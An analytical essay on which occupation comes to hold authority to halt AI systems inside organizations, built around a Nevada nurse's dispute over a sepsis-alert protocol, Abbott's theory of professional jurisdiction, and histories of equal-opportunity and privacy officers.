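# Which occupation ends up owning AI oversight inside organizations

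## What it means to own AI oversight

AI oversight is the work of watching an AI system in use, judging whether it is acting acceptably, and intervening when it is not. It is one part of AI governance, the policies, reviews and records by which an organization decides which AI to use and how. An organization can assign oversight to the nurses or loan officers who use the system, the engineers who maintain it, the lawyers and auditors who check on other departments, or people in new jobs with AI in the title. An occupation owns AI oversight when colleagues treat the work as belonging to it and accept its members' judgment that a system has to stop. The sociologist Andrew Abbott calls a recognized claim of this kind a jurisdiction.

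### A sepsis alert in Henderson, Nevada

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) recounts a shift he worked in the emergency department a few years earlier. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that clinicians try to treat within hours. The flag prompted the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, to tell Hart to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous (IV) fluids, as the protocol required.

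Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual large volume of fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted that he go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case and said only that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of care teams. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), an earlier version written with the Associated Press, reports that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of IV fluids and does not mention dopamine. It also reports that Hart "raised his concern" with the supervising nurse, but does not mention an outright refusal. The woman may have received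 both treatments, but the refusal, which matters most here, rests on one article. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of AI failures, draws on the same article and lists the product and its developer as unknown.

Neither account settles whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been right. If Hart read the situation correctly, the hospital's instruction to give fluids to any flagged patient endangered her. In a workplace, AI software usually comes with a rule about what to do next, and someone has to be able to stop that rule as well as the software. People who talk about stopping an AI system often mean only the software.

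The rule had a reasonable basis. Dignity Health, which runs St. Rose, had built its own sepsis software on top of its patient records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Dignity Health fights sepsis with natural language processing, targeted alerts*. A dashboard counted down 180 minutes while staff completed the treatment steps. Joseph Colorafi, then the company's chief medical information officer, said that mortality fell by 3% for every 10% rise in compliance with those steps. It is unknown whether that software produced Hart's alert. But a charge nurse at such a company had good reason to think that hesitation kills patients, and for most patients with sepsis that may well be true.

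### Four powers to stop a system

Halting authority is the recognized right to stop an AI system, and it comes in four sizes.

| Power | What it means | Who held it in Hart's case |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refusing an AI system before anyone puts it into use | Presumably leaders above the emergency department |
| Override | Rejecting a single output or action while the system stays in use | Hart, over his own acts; the physician, over the patient's treatment |
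| Suspend | Taking a system out of use for a time, in one unit or the whole organization | No one at the bedside, as far as either account shows |
| Withdraw | Ending the use of a system for good | Presumably leaders above the emergency department |

Override was the only power anyone used that day, and Hart's share of it had a legal basis. Under the Nevada Administrative Code (2019), a registered nurse must verify that an order is appropriate and that the record shows no contraindication, and may refuse an order while taking "appropriate action to ensure the safety of a patient." Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS) 449.205 also forbids a hospital to retaliate against a nurse who refuses conduct that would breach the duty to protect patients from harm.

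That power covered only Hart's own actions. He could decline to hang the bag of fluid, but he could not cancel the protocol for this patient or prescribe something else, and nothing in either account suggests that he could have stopped the charge nurse from giving the fluids or assigning the patient to another nurse. Under the same Nevada regulation, registered nurses take orders only from physicians, physician assistants, dentists, podiatric physicians and advanced practice nurses. A charge nurse is not on that list, so the authority for the instruction to Hart presumably came from the protocol, which neither nurse had the power to change.

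The physician could end the argument because a physician can replace one treatment with another. The reporting rules also favored the physician. American hospitals report on their sepsis care under a federal quality measure, which sets a standard dose of 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or about two liters for a 70-kilogram person. A smaller volume can satisfy the measure if the record gives an acceptable reason, such as renal failure or concern for fluid overload (Quality Reporting Center, 2024). The reason has to come from the ordering physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant. Hart's objection was an acceptable reason, but a bedside nurse could not enter it.

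Such patients are not rare. *SEP-1 adapts to volume concerns*, from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, describes a study in which 19% to 36% of emergency patients had at least one plausible risk factor for harm from large volumes of fluid. It dates the exception to January 2022. No one has published the date of Hart's shift, so it is unclear whether the exception existed then.

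The physician's power was also limited. The dopamine order protected one woman but left the alert running, so the next dialysis patient could have set off the same sequence. An emergency physician outranks a nurse at the bedside, but neither can rewrite the protocol alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a hospital may use electronic order sets and protocols only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leadership have reviewed and approved them.

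Organizations can design these powers deliberately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical example from radiology in which an AI tool reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who spots a false result overrides it and corrects the report. A safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, a radiology committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it handles badly and informs its supplier. Each person knows which power is theirs, and a problem that one of them cannot fix passes to the next. In Hart's account, the problem passed from one person to another only because a physician was within earshot.

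At CommonSpirit Health, the 150-hospital parent of Dignity Health, a 25-member committee now holds the powers to block and withdraw AI. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. The committee also dropped the supplier of an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, because the company could not meet CommonSpirit's patient data requirements. Chief information officer Daniel Barchi summed up the decision as "You're out." The two sides were renegotiating an existing contract, so this looks more like a withdrawal than a block.

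No single occupation owns CommonSpirit's committee, which meets every two weeks. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit* lists nurses, physicians, researchers, lawyers, risk professionals, ethicists, and privacy and compliance leaders among the members. Anita Ho, a vice president of ethics at the company, said in Catholic Health World's *CommonSpirit reviews clinical, ethical aspects in data and AI decision-making* (2025) that some evaluations had brought supplier negotiations to "a complete stop" over privacy and human dignity.

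So the parent company can say no, and has. None of these accounts shows that the committee existed on the day of Hart's shift or that it ever reviewed the sepsis alert. The refusals its leaders describe in any detail concern privacy and the use of data, which a lawyer or an ethicist can judge from a contract. A dialysis catheter under a hospital gown has to be noticed at the bedside, and none of the three articles describes how a nurse's refusal in Henderson would reach the committee's agenda.

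Barchi has also promised that a clinician will always stand between an AI tool and a patient when a diagnosis or an action is at stake. Hart's emergency department already had two clinicians in that position, but they disagreed, and Barchi's promise does not establish whose judgment prevails in such a case.

### Responsibility, blame and authority

Owning AI oversight can involve responsibility, blame and authority, which people often confuse. Responsibility is a duty someone has in advance, such as checking an order. Blame is what falls on a person after harm. Authority is the recognized right to stop the thing that might cause the harm. Organizations often assign the three separately.

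Gaube and colleagues list responsibility and authority separately in their template for planning oversight. Responsibility covers the monitoring and intervention that overseers must carry out, and authority covers decision-making power, "such as the ability to halt the system." They warn against giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do so. Citing M. C. Elish, they add that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organizations.

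Hart's position shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. If he had obeyed and the woman's lungs had filled with fluid, an investigator would have asked why he went ahead, since Nevada's regulation made him responsible for checking the order and the catheter was in plain view. If he had refused and the woman had died of untreated sepsis with no physician nearby, he would have been the nurse who ignored both an alert and a direct instruction. He could have been blamed either way, while the people with authority over the alert were not in the room. Scientific American writes that "the aftermath still belongs to the clinician" when an alert is hard to explain.

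The ban on retaliation only partly softens this. It protects a nurse whose refusal keeps to the duty to protect patients, but whether a particular refusal met that duty can be disputed afterward. The definition of retaliation in the Nevada Revised Statutes also has a wide exception for steps that an employer takes "in the normal course of employment or as a form of discipline." Euronews reported that the union National Nurses United has been pressing hospitals to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

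Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity: an organization designates particular people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. By that standard, Hart was not overseeing the alert, since neither account suggests that anyone had assigned him to watch it. He caught the problem because checking orders is part of nursing a patient. A good deal of AI oversight probably happens this way, as a by-product of some other job, and a count of people with "AI" in their titles would miss it. The definition is still reasonable, because an organization that relies on whoever happens to notice a problem has no grounds for expecting that someone will notice the next one.

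According to the same paper, a person needs permission, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with others who share the task in order to intervene. Hart had the skill, willingness and understanding, but permission for only one act. A committee at company headquarters has much broader permission but cannot see the patient. Much of the difficulty in assigning AI oversight is that people in the occupations closest to a system's mistakes can seldom turn it off.

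### Who gets the authority, and whom they can use it against

An occupation here means a recognized kind of work with its own training and name, such as nursing, medicine, law, auditing or software engineering. It is different from a job title. A hospital's chief AI officer may be a physician, a lawyer or an engineer by occupation, with that occupation's habits and loyalties. Status is how highly colleagues regard a person or an occupation, and it can differ from formal rank. The charge nurse outranked Hart on the shift, although both were nurses. The physician may not have managed anyone in the room, but a single order from the physician ended the dispute. We cannot tell from Hart's case how much of this was due to status and how much to the legal right to prescribe, since physicians have both.

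The deployer is the organization that uses an AI system in its own work, here the hospital and its parent. The vendor is the outside company that builds, supplies or runs the system. A deployer that builds its own system, as Dignity Health did with its sepsis software, can switch it off without asking anyone. A deployer's control over a vendor's product depends on the contract and the settings the vendor exposes. A control function is a department that checks other departments, such as compliance, risk management or internal audit. None appears in Hart's story, though compliance and risk staff sit on CommonSpirit's committee.

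Organizations that deploy AI mostly have to work out oversight for themselves. According to Scientific American, AI tools have no single gatekeeper like the regulator that must approve new drugs before hospitals can use them, and hospitals often have to validate the tools on their own. Some drop a product after a trial, as UC Davis Health did with a wearable monitor. Many organizations have not yet settled who makes that decision.

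This raises two questions: which occupation gets halting authority, and over which of the four powers, and whether its members can use that authority against higher-status colleagues and against a vendor with a contract and a product to defend. The specific power matters because the right to override a single alert is much narrower than the right to withdraw a product from 150 hospitals. An occupation could also get the title and still be unable to use the authority against such opposition. Hart held out against another nurse, with a physician close enough to hear. Neither account indicates what would have happened if the physician had been the one insisting on the fluids.

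## How occupations win control of work

A nurse's duty to check an order and a physician's right to write one came out of a long contest between the two occupations. Andrew Abbott built a general theory from such contests, first in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an article about lawyers, and then in a book, *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier sociologists had mostly studied how professions organize themselves through schools, associations, licenses and codes of ethics, and Abbott thought they had neglected the work itself. Occupations compete for work, and he argued that a profession's history is mainly about which work it took from other occupations, lost to them or agreed to share.

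For the article, Abbott counted complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in the reports of lawyers' associations, in England from 1870 to 1940 and in New York and Pennsylvania from 1910 to 1950. The English lawyers competed mainly with the state, and the American lawyers with corporations. In England, a public register of land ownership threatened the largest part of solicitors' work, the paperwork for property sales. "I regard any approach to the registration of land as a public calamity," W. Golden told a Law Society meeting in 1897. In New York, the bar fought trust companies, which used salaried lawyers to draw up wills for their customers.

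### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divides professional work into three acts. Diagnosis means gathering the facts of a case and fitting them to a category the profession recognizes. Treatment means acting on the problem. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. *Muscling in and Making Space* (2025), a study of surgical care for older people, quotes his summary of what specialized knowledge lets an occupation do: "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it."

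Inference makes work professional. A task that needs none becomes routine, and a profession will struggle to keep it from cheaper workers or a machine. If a task is nearly all inference, outsiders cannot tell skill from guesswork. In Henderson, the software classified the patient and the protocol fixed the treatment, so the hospital had removed the need for inference at the bedside in ordinary cases, but a patient with failing kidneys still required it.

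Abstract knowledge lets a profession take over work it never did before. *The professions as an object of study*, an essay on Abbott's book, quotes his claim that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks." Beauticians can obtain licenses and real estate agents can write ethics codes, but neither occupation can use a theory to show that another's problem is really its own. Medicine can do this with heavy drinking, which a priest sees as a sin and a police officer as an offense. Once people accept that it is a disease, they send the drinker to a doctor. Medicine claimed obesity and childhood hyperactivity in the same way. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, uses this part of the theory to study how a specialty takes over existing problems by redefining them.

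### Three audiences for a claim

An occupation has to persuade others that the work belongs to it. According to *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011), Abbott thought this happens in three arenas: the law, public opinion and the workplace. Doctors, for example, have exclusive control over surgery, and statutes, public opinion and hospital procedure all support that control (*Working Under the Gun*, 2021).

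Success with one audience does not guarantee success with the others. *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) applies Abbott's theory to the large accounting firms, which began expanding into other professional services in the 1980s and offered legal services through joint practices in several countries. In the United States, a rule against sharing fees with nonlawyers blocked them. A commission of the American Bar Association (ABA) recommended relaxing the rule in July 2000, but the association's House of Delegates refused. State bars kept debating the change until the Enron accounting scandal broke in late 2001. The accountants knew as much tax law as before, but the scandal destroyed their credibility with the public and ended the campaign.

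Boundaries between occupations are much vaguer in the workplace than in law. Between 1937 and 1944, national bodies of lawyers signed agreements with collection agencies, insurance adjusters, trust companies, real estate agents and accountants to divide up work. Abbott paid these agreements little attention because his sources showed that people in those other lines of work ignored them. Staff also learn each other's jobs. Johannessen (2018), in *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, studied how nurses in Norway pick up a working version of medical knowledge on the job, which blurs the line between nursing and medicine regardless of the legal boundary.

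### Vacant work

Professions grow when work becomes vacant, either because it is new or because an earlier occupation has lost control of it. According to Nnona, the causes of vacancies in Abbott's account include new technology, new forms of business organization, social movements and changes in what a society accepts as good authority. These changes most affect the occupations closest to them. Occupations also create vacancies by attacking a weakened neighbor. Sometimes a new job fills the vacancy. *Reconfiguring health workforce* (2016) connects disputes between health professions with the spread of roles such as case managers and physician associates.

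An occupation can also lose work without a fight. In 1892 the president of the Law Society said that the commercial disputes of the City of London had practically left the High Court. Merchants were tired of the delay and expense, and were taking their disputes to arbitrators they chose themselves. Abbott found little evidence that lawyers attacked the arbitrators. A study of open conflicts alone would miss this kind of loss. AI oversight could pass to a vendor in much the same way, through a default setting or a monitoring service that nobody thought to dispute.

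### How contests end

Most contests end in a compromise. Kroezen and colleagues quote Abbott's explanation that "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around," and list five limited settlements besides full control.

- Full jurisdiction gives one profession the whole task. Surgeons were once a lowly craft, separate from the physicians who looked down on them. Surgery is now part of medicine, and medicine shares it with no one.
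- Subordination leaves one profession in charge of another that does part of the work. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, note that Abbott described nursing as the result of a lost power struggle with medicine.
- Intellectual jurisdiction means controlling the knowledge while others practice. Under British "patient group directions," a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes instructions for supplying a named medicine in a defined situation, and a nurse then applies them. The sepsis protocol in Henderson had a similar form.
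- Division of labor splits a task into parts of equal standing. American courts ruled against accountants who did tax work in 1948 and 1954, but the Treasury took the accountants' side and Congress settled the matter in 1965. Accountants may represent taxpayers before the tax agency, while lawyers have kept most of the litigation.
- Advisory jurisdiction is the right to interpret or soften what another profession does. Abbott's chapter on personal problems, such as grief and anxiety, ends with a section titled "The Clergy Surrender." A hospital chaplain today can help a patient make sense of an illness but has no say over the treatment.
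- Client differentiation gives different groups different customers. Pennsylvania had 96 lawyers per 100,000 people in 1910 and 86 in 1920, with a large and steady decline in the countryside. Abbott concluded that people who were not lawyers did much of the legal work.

The same two occupations can divide work differently in different places. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications on nurse prescribing and found that nurses in some countries prescribed independently, while in others they did so only under a physician's supervision.

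### Noticing, judging and acting

AI oversight divides into three tasks that roughly match Abbott's three acts: noticing a fault, judging whether it matters, and acting on it. Several occupations have plausible claims to each task, based on different knowledge.

| Task | Who can claim it | On what knowledge | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | Nurses, loan officers and others who use the system | The particular patient or customer | Patterns across thousands of cases |
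| | Data scientists and engineers | Statistics and the system's design | Anything nobody recorded |
| Judging whether it matters | Physicians, senior lenders and other experts in the field | The harm a given error does | Legal exposure; errors outside their field |
| | Lawyers, compliance and risk staff | Rules, liability and the organization's tolerance for loss | Harm that breaks no rule |
| Acting on it | The professional in charge of the case | What to do instead for this person | The next case |
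| | Engineers and vendor staff | How to change the system or turn it off | What the work looks like without it |
| | Executives and committees | Budgets, contracts and competing priorities | Detail |

Suppose a sepsis alert flags dialysis patients too often. A nurse may see the problem on the first shift, but only as one odd case. A data scientist can find the pattern months later if someone recorded which patients were on dialysis and what happened to them.

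Occupations will probably compete hardest over judging. The data scientist could call the pattern a calibration error, meaning the system's risk scores run too high for this group, and propose a new threshold. A kidney specialist could call it a danger to patients and want the fluid rule changed first. A lawyer might see a liability, and an internal auditor might see a failure of the hospital's controls. All four could be right, but each description calls for a different remedy and a different expert, so the occupation whose description colleagues adopt will have a large say in what happens next. Medicine made the same move when it described heavy drinking as a disease.

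Who can act depends more on position than on knowledge. An engineer may be able to turn off the sepsis alert in a few minutes, but has no basis for predicting how many cases the staff would then catch late. The physician can estimate that number but may have no access to the controls. An executive can order either of them to proceed, usually based on what one of them has said.

### What the theory predicts

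Schönfelder and Nilsen object that Abbott's concept of jurisdiction "lacks empirically testable parameters." The criticism is fair, because almost any outcome fits the theory if full control, subordination and an advisory role all count as settlements. Each prediction below therefore comes with an observation that would count against it. The predictions apply the theory to AI oversight, which Abbott did not discuss in 1988.

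1. The power to override a single output will stay with whichever occupation already controls the case. A radiologist can see a false result, weigh it and correct the report without anyone's help, so one owner is likely. It would count against the theory if hospitals or banks moved these decisions to a central AI team and the professionals accepted it.

2. The powers to suspend and withdraw a system will end in divided settlements wherever faults show up only across many cases. Finding such a fault takes statistics, judging it takes knowledge of the field, and stopping the system takes control over the software or the contract. The contrary evidence would be a single occupation that held both powers in most organizations, in several industries, without needing anyone else's agreement.

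3. Higher-status occupations will keep the judging and hand the noticing down. Nurses will report and physicians will decide. How far this goes should vary by country. Sweden and Germany have nearly the same number of nurses per physician, 2.9 and 3.0, but Schönfelder and Nilsen describe Swedish nurses as highly autonomous and German nurses as subordinate to medicine. If nurses or clerks routinely suspended systems on their own judgment, and their superiors treated this as normal, the prediction would fail.

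4. Lower-status occupations will gain wider powers where the employer's main aim is efficiency. Kroezen and colleagues found that efficiency appeared to lead to more extensive prescribing rights for nurses, though they offer this as a possible mechanism and did not test it. Evidence against it would be hospitals that used AI to spare physicians' time and still gave nurses no more authority over it than other hospitals did.

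5. The title will go to an occupation whose concepts apply to many systems at once. "Risk" and "compliance" fit a sepsis alert, a hiring tool and a chatbot equally well, while expertise in one product does not travel. Organizations that mostly put product specialists in charge, or people whose only relevant qualification was a short AI certificate, would be evidence against this.

6. The person named on paper will often differ from the person who stops the system. The prediction fails if researchers who watch real incidents find that the stops mostly come from the people whom the policy names.

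The second and fifth predictions can both be true in one organization. A compliance officer could hold the title for AI oversight and still need a physician and an engineer to suspend anything.

A single new profession could in principle take over the whole field. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023) proposes a legal route, in which a professional body would set educational requirements and reserve certain practices for its members, as in medicine and civil engineering. But according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), AI developers lack the long shared history and common aims that would make them a single profession, and information professions lack sanctions that can take away a member's livelihood.

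A statute could supply the sanctions but not the abstract knowledge, and on Abbott's theory a license without such knowledge leaves an occupation in the same position as beauticians. Members of the new profession would have to judge whether a fluid order endangers a kidney patient and whether a lending model treats applicants unfairly. If the same methods came to predict serious failures in both medicine and lending, a single occupation would be much more likely to own AI oversight. Until then, licensed AI overseers would probably depend on physicians and lenders to make these judgments, so oversight would in practice still be divided among occupations.

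### Employers, networks and committees

Nearly everyone who oversees AI inside an organization is an employee, and employers decide who does what. A bank, for example, can give any employee the power to suspend a system. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011) observe in *Professions and organizations* that sociologists of the professions, including Abbott, have concentrated on the professions' strategies, although organizations increasingly shape professional identities and regulation. If they are right, a theory of competition between occupations may misidentify the competitors.

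Abbott's own evidence answers part of this objection. Corporations were American lawyers' chief rivals, so employers were in the contest from the beginning. The New York bar complained in 1931 that trust company lawyers were trying to serve two masters, the company and the customer, and an AI overseer whose employer profits from the system is in a similar position. Licensing also limits what an employer can assign, since no hospital can authorize a clerk to prescribe dopamine. But this reply is much weaker outside licensed work. Few laws reserve the job of judging a faulty chatbot for a particular occupation. In a retailer or a software company, the employer's preferences may explain most of the outcome, with occupations serving mainly as pools of candidates.

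The sociologist Gil Eyal made a deeper objection in a 2013 article on the rise in autism diagnoses. Eyal separates experts, the people who claim a task, from expertise, the network of people, devices, concepts and institutions needed to perform it. Asking only which profession won misses most of that network. Autism remained a rare diagnosis until large residential institutions for children with intellectual disabilities began to close. Parents then worked with psychologists and therapists to build new ways of recognizing and treating the condition. Parents had no license or monopoly, but the network grew stronger by sharing knowledge with them.

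AI oversight fits Eyal's description well. Catching the dialysis problem might take a nurse's observation, a field in the patient record, a vendor's log and a data scientist's query, and no occupation controls all four. Abbott's theory can partly account for this. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* (2018) draws on it to argue that organizations as well as individuals supply expertise, often with the help of databases, classifications and expert systems. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026) is closer to Eyal's position. It favors the view that expertise arises from relations among people and their circumstances, and that nobody can separate it from those relations and write it down.

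Still, Eyal's argument is mostly about noticing and judging. A network can detect a fault, but a hospital has to recognize some person or body as entitled to turn the alert off, and other people will dispute that right. Abbott's question therefore still applies to the authority to halt a system, though whoever holds that authority may depend on logs and dashboards that belong to someone else. If a compliance officer has the authority but learns of faults only through a vendor's monthly summary, the vendor can keep the officer from using it by leaving faults out.

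Managers may also prefer a committee to any single profession because it spreads blame, combines several kinds of knowledge and prevents one department from blocking a project it dislikes. CommonSpirit seems to have deliberately avoided choosing an owner by using a mixed committee. Abbott's terms only partly describe such a body. Kroezen and colleagues met the same difficulty with patient group directions and assigned intellectual jurisdiction to the team that wrote them. That description is reasonable, but it stretches Abbott's theory, which treats professions as the competitors.

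A committee may also hide the fact that one occupation has already won control of the work. Its membership list is poor evidence of whether this has happened. Better evidence is who sets the agenda, who drafts the recommendation and what happens when members disagree. If a physician's objection ends the discussion while a nurse's objection leads to a request for more data, medicine controls the decision. If a nurse, a lawyer and an engineer could each stop a system alone, and their colleagues accepted this, the committee would have reached a settlement that is not on Abbott's list.

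## How earlier oversight jobs were formed

In the United States, personnel managers took charge of equal opportunity in the 1960s and 1970s, and privacy officers and information security officers became common from the 1990s on. In each case, a new rule or risk created work that nobody in the company clearly owned, and an occupation had to persuade the employer to hand it over.

### Personnel managers and equal opportunity

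In March 1961 President Kennedy ordered companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" to end discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed job discrimination by private employers generally. Neither text defined discrimination. The sociologist Frank Dobbin recounts in *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009) that most managers never imagined the law applied to their companies.

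Enforcement changed employers' minds. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which had excluded black applicants by testing them for skills the jobs did not use. A year later Congress let the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission bring its own lawsuits. According to Dobbin and Sutton's *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998), lawsuits against employers under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 rose from a few hundred a year at the start of the 1970s to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade.

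Personnel managers had spent the 1950s negotiating with unions, hiring people and running benefits. As unions declined, so did much of that work, and the managers offered executives the tools they already had. Job posting and grievance procedures came from union contracts, test validation from industrial psychology, and written performance reviews from the standard personnel manual. Lockheed's staff in Marietta, Georgia, were the first to do this, soon after the company won a billion-dollar air force contract.

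Dobbin argues that lawyers, the obvious rivals to personnel managers, did not much want the job because they balked at recommending remedies that no court had approved. Personnel managers told executives that their procedures would keep the company out of court, although nobody had shown that the procedures reduced discrimination. Dobbin thinks that having personnel managers in the job shaped what compliance came to mean. Accountants might have built systems to find unequal wages, and lawyers might have written down more employee rights.

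The occupations were not competing for a state license. "It is now the CEO, not the king, who grants professional licenses," Dobbin writes. His point partly answers the objection that Abbott's theory neglects employers, because occupations still compete but the chief executive decides which one wins.

By the end of the twentieth century, the personnel profession had grown tenfold while the workforce had doubled. Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 employers and found that 40% had an equal opportunity office by the mid-1980s, although none of the legislation encouraged employers to create one. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement, personnel staff defended their programs as good management and renamed them "diversity management." Employers kept creating these offices after the legal pressure eased.

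Equal opportunity specialists usually worked inside the personnel department. A rule quoted in *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) required federal contractors to give the responsible staff member "authority, resources, support of and access to top management." In daily work, the specialists exercised power largely by asking questions. A diversity manager at a Massachusetts electronics company, quoted in *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015), described pushback from managers over internal openings: "I would keep asking—why this person, why not that person?" The diversity manager was persistent but had an advisory role, and did not mention a veto.

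### What courts accept as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that compliance offices spread because companies cannot prove that they comply with a vague law. A company instead creates something visible, such as an office, a written policy or a complaints panel, and other companies copy it. Judges, who have no better standard, then treat the structures they see at respected employers as evidence of compliance. The regulated companies therefore help decide what the law requires.

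Edelman called such structures symbolic because they signal that a company pays attention to the law. They can also have practical effects, but the signal protects the company whether or not they do.

The evidence for the early steps is good. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organizations over time and concluded that employers adopted due process because the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. *Organizations and Law*, a set of podcast episode notes from Talking About Organizations, summarizes her 1992 article on how organizations had to work out for themselves what "discrimination" meant.

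In 2011 Edelman and four coauthors published an analysis of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. For example, Dobbin notes that 95% of employers already had grievance procedures for sexual harassment before the two 1998 Supreme Court decisions that many people credit with persuading companies to adopt them.

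None of this proves that the structures were ineffective. Stronger evidence comes from a study by Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, cited by Dobbin and colleagues, in which companies with grievance systems did not have fewer civil rights complaints to the government. Dobbin told the Harvard Gazette in 2009 that many equal opportunity policies had stressed process over outcomes, so programs could flourish whether or not they produced measurable results.

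If a law told companies to provide "appropriate human oversight" of AI and said little more, Edelman's theory would predict that many companies would appoint AI officers, form committees and write policies. It would also predict that courts would give companies credit for these measures before anyone knew whether they had stopped a harmful system.

### Measures that changed who became a manager

The main reply to Edelman is that some structures do change outcomes, and Kalev and colleagues supplied the best-known evidence. They matched the annual reports on race and sex that larger private employers file with the EEOC to a telephone survey on when each workplace had adopted each diversity program. Their data cover 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They compared each workplace with itself before and after adoption and adjusted for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year, so fixed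 differences between workplaces cannot explain the results.

The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to a particular group. If the group holds a share *p* of management jobs, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). A dash means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
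| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | 39% | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity ratings for managers | 19% | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | 11% | – | +24% | – |

The top three measures, which make a particular person or group responsible for progress, produced the most consistent gains. Training, which tries to change individual managers, did little here. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) still describe the research record on antibias training as "not promising."

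The gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the committee raised black women's share of management jobs from 1.4% to about 1.8%. Appointing full-time staff raised black men's share from 2.1% to 2.4%.

Dobbin and colleagues extended the analysis to 816 workplaces, more ethnic groups and a different set of personnel practices. Their result on grievance procedures is the most useful for AI oversight, because these procedures were the closest to halting authority of any measure in either study. They gave a panel the power to discipline managers and overturn their decisions. After employers adopted them, representation in management fell for six of the seven underrepresented groups. Mandatory job tests for managers, which also limit a manager's discretion, had negative effects on six groups as well.

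Dobbin and colleagues attribute this to resistance. Managers who resent a control can ignore test results or punish employees who complain, and almost 40% of the 99,412 charges the EEOC received in 2012 cited retaliation. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had data only on who held management jobs, so they could not observe the resistance itself.

Monitoring helped, though often only by canceling out harm from the practices themselves. The researchers estimated how the effects of five practices on eight groups changed when a workplace had a diversity manager or a federal contract, which exposed it to government review. Of the 80 estimates, 27 showed a significant improvement in diversity and three showed a significant worsening. Even with a diversity manager, grievance procedures had mixed results, with black men gaining and white women, Hispanic women and Asian men losing.

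The article says that diversity managers increased the presence of all seven groups, but its estimates support this for only five. The estimate for Hispanic men is slightly negative, and the one for Asian men is too uncertain to show an increase.

The two studies are not fully independent, because both use the same 833 interviews. In those interviews, personnel staff often had to date decisions made decades earlier. An employer that appoints a diversity officer may also have become more serious about diversity that year for some other reason. Kalev and colleagues tested for this by adding markers for unknown events two or three years before adoption and by dropping employers that never adopted the program, and the results held. These checks make that explanation less likely, but they cannot fully replace an experiment.

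The reply to Edelman is probably right about committees and dedicated staff, but her suspicion looks justified for grievance procedures. The results are evidence for giving someone the job of asking questions. Neither study recorded whether a diversity officer could block an appointment, so we can't tell whether a veto would have added anything.

### Privacy officers

Corporate privacy work in the United States also grew out of vague law. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices, began to pursue companies that broke the privacy promises on their websites. No general statute defined how much privacy a company owed its customers. More specific rules took effect in 2003, when federal health privacy rules began requiring hospitals and insurers to name a privacy official, and a California law began requiring companies to tell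 people when an intruder had obtained their unencrypted personal data.

The California law gave privacy staff a useful argument, since a careless decision could now end in a public letter to every customer.

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, examines corporate privacy officers through interviews in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. At leading American and German companies, senior privacy officers took part in strategy and product design. In France and Spain, the work more often consisted of meeting the regulator's formal requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the American officers' influence partly to the combination of vague law and an active regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Executives could not look up what the FTC would object to next, so they needed someone who could make a good guess.

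This closely resembles Dobbin's account. He also uses France as the contrast, because French employers expected the courts to leave discrimination law unchanged and did not build elaborate codes of their own.

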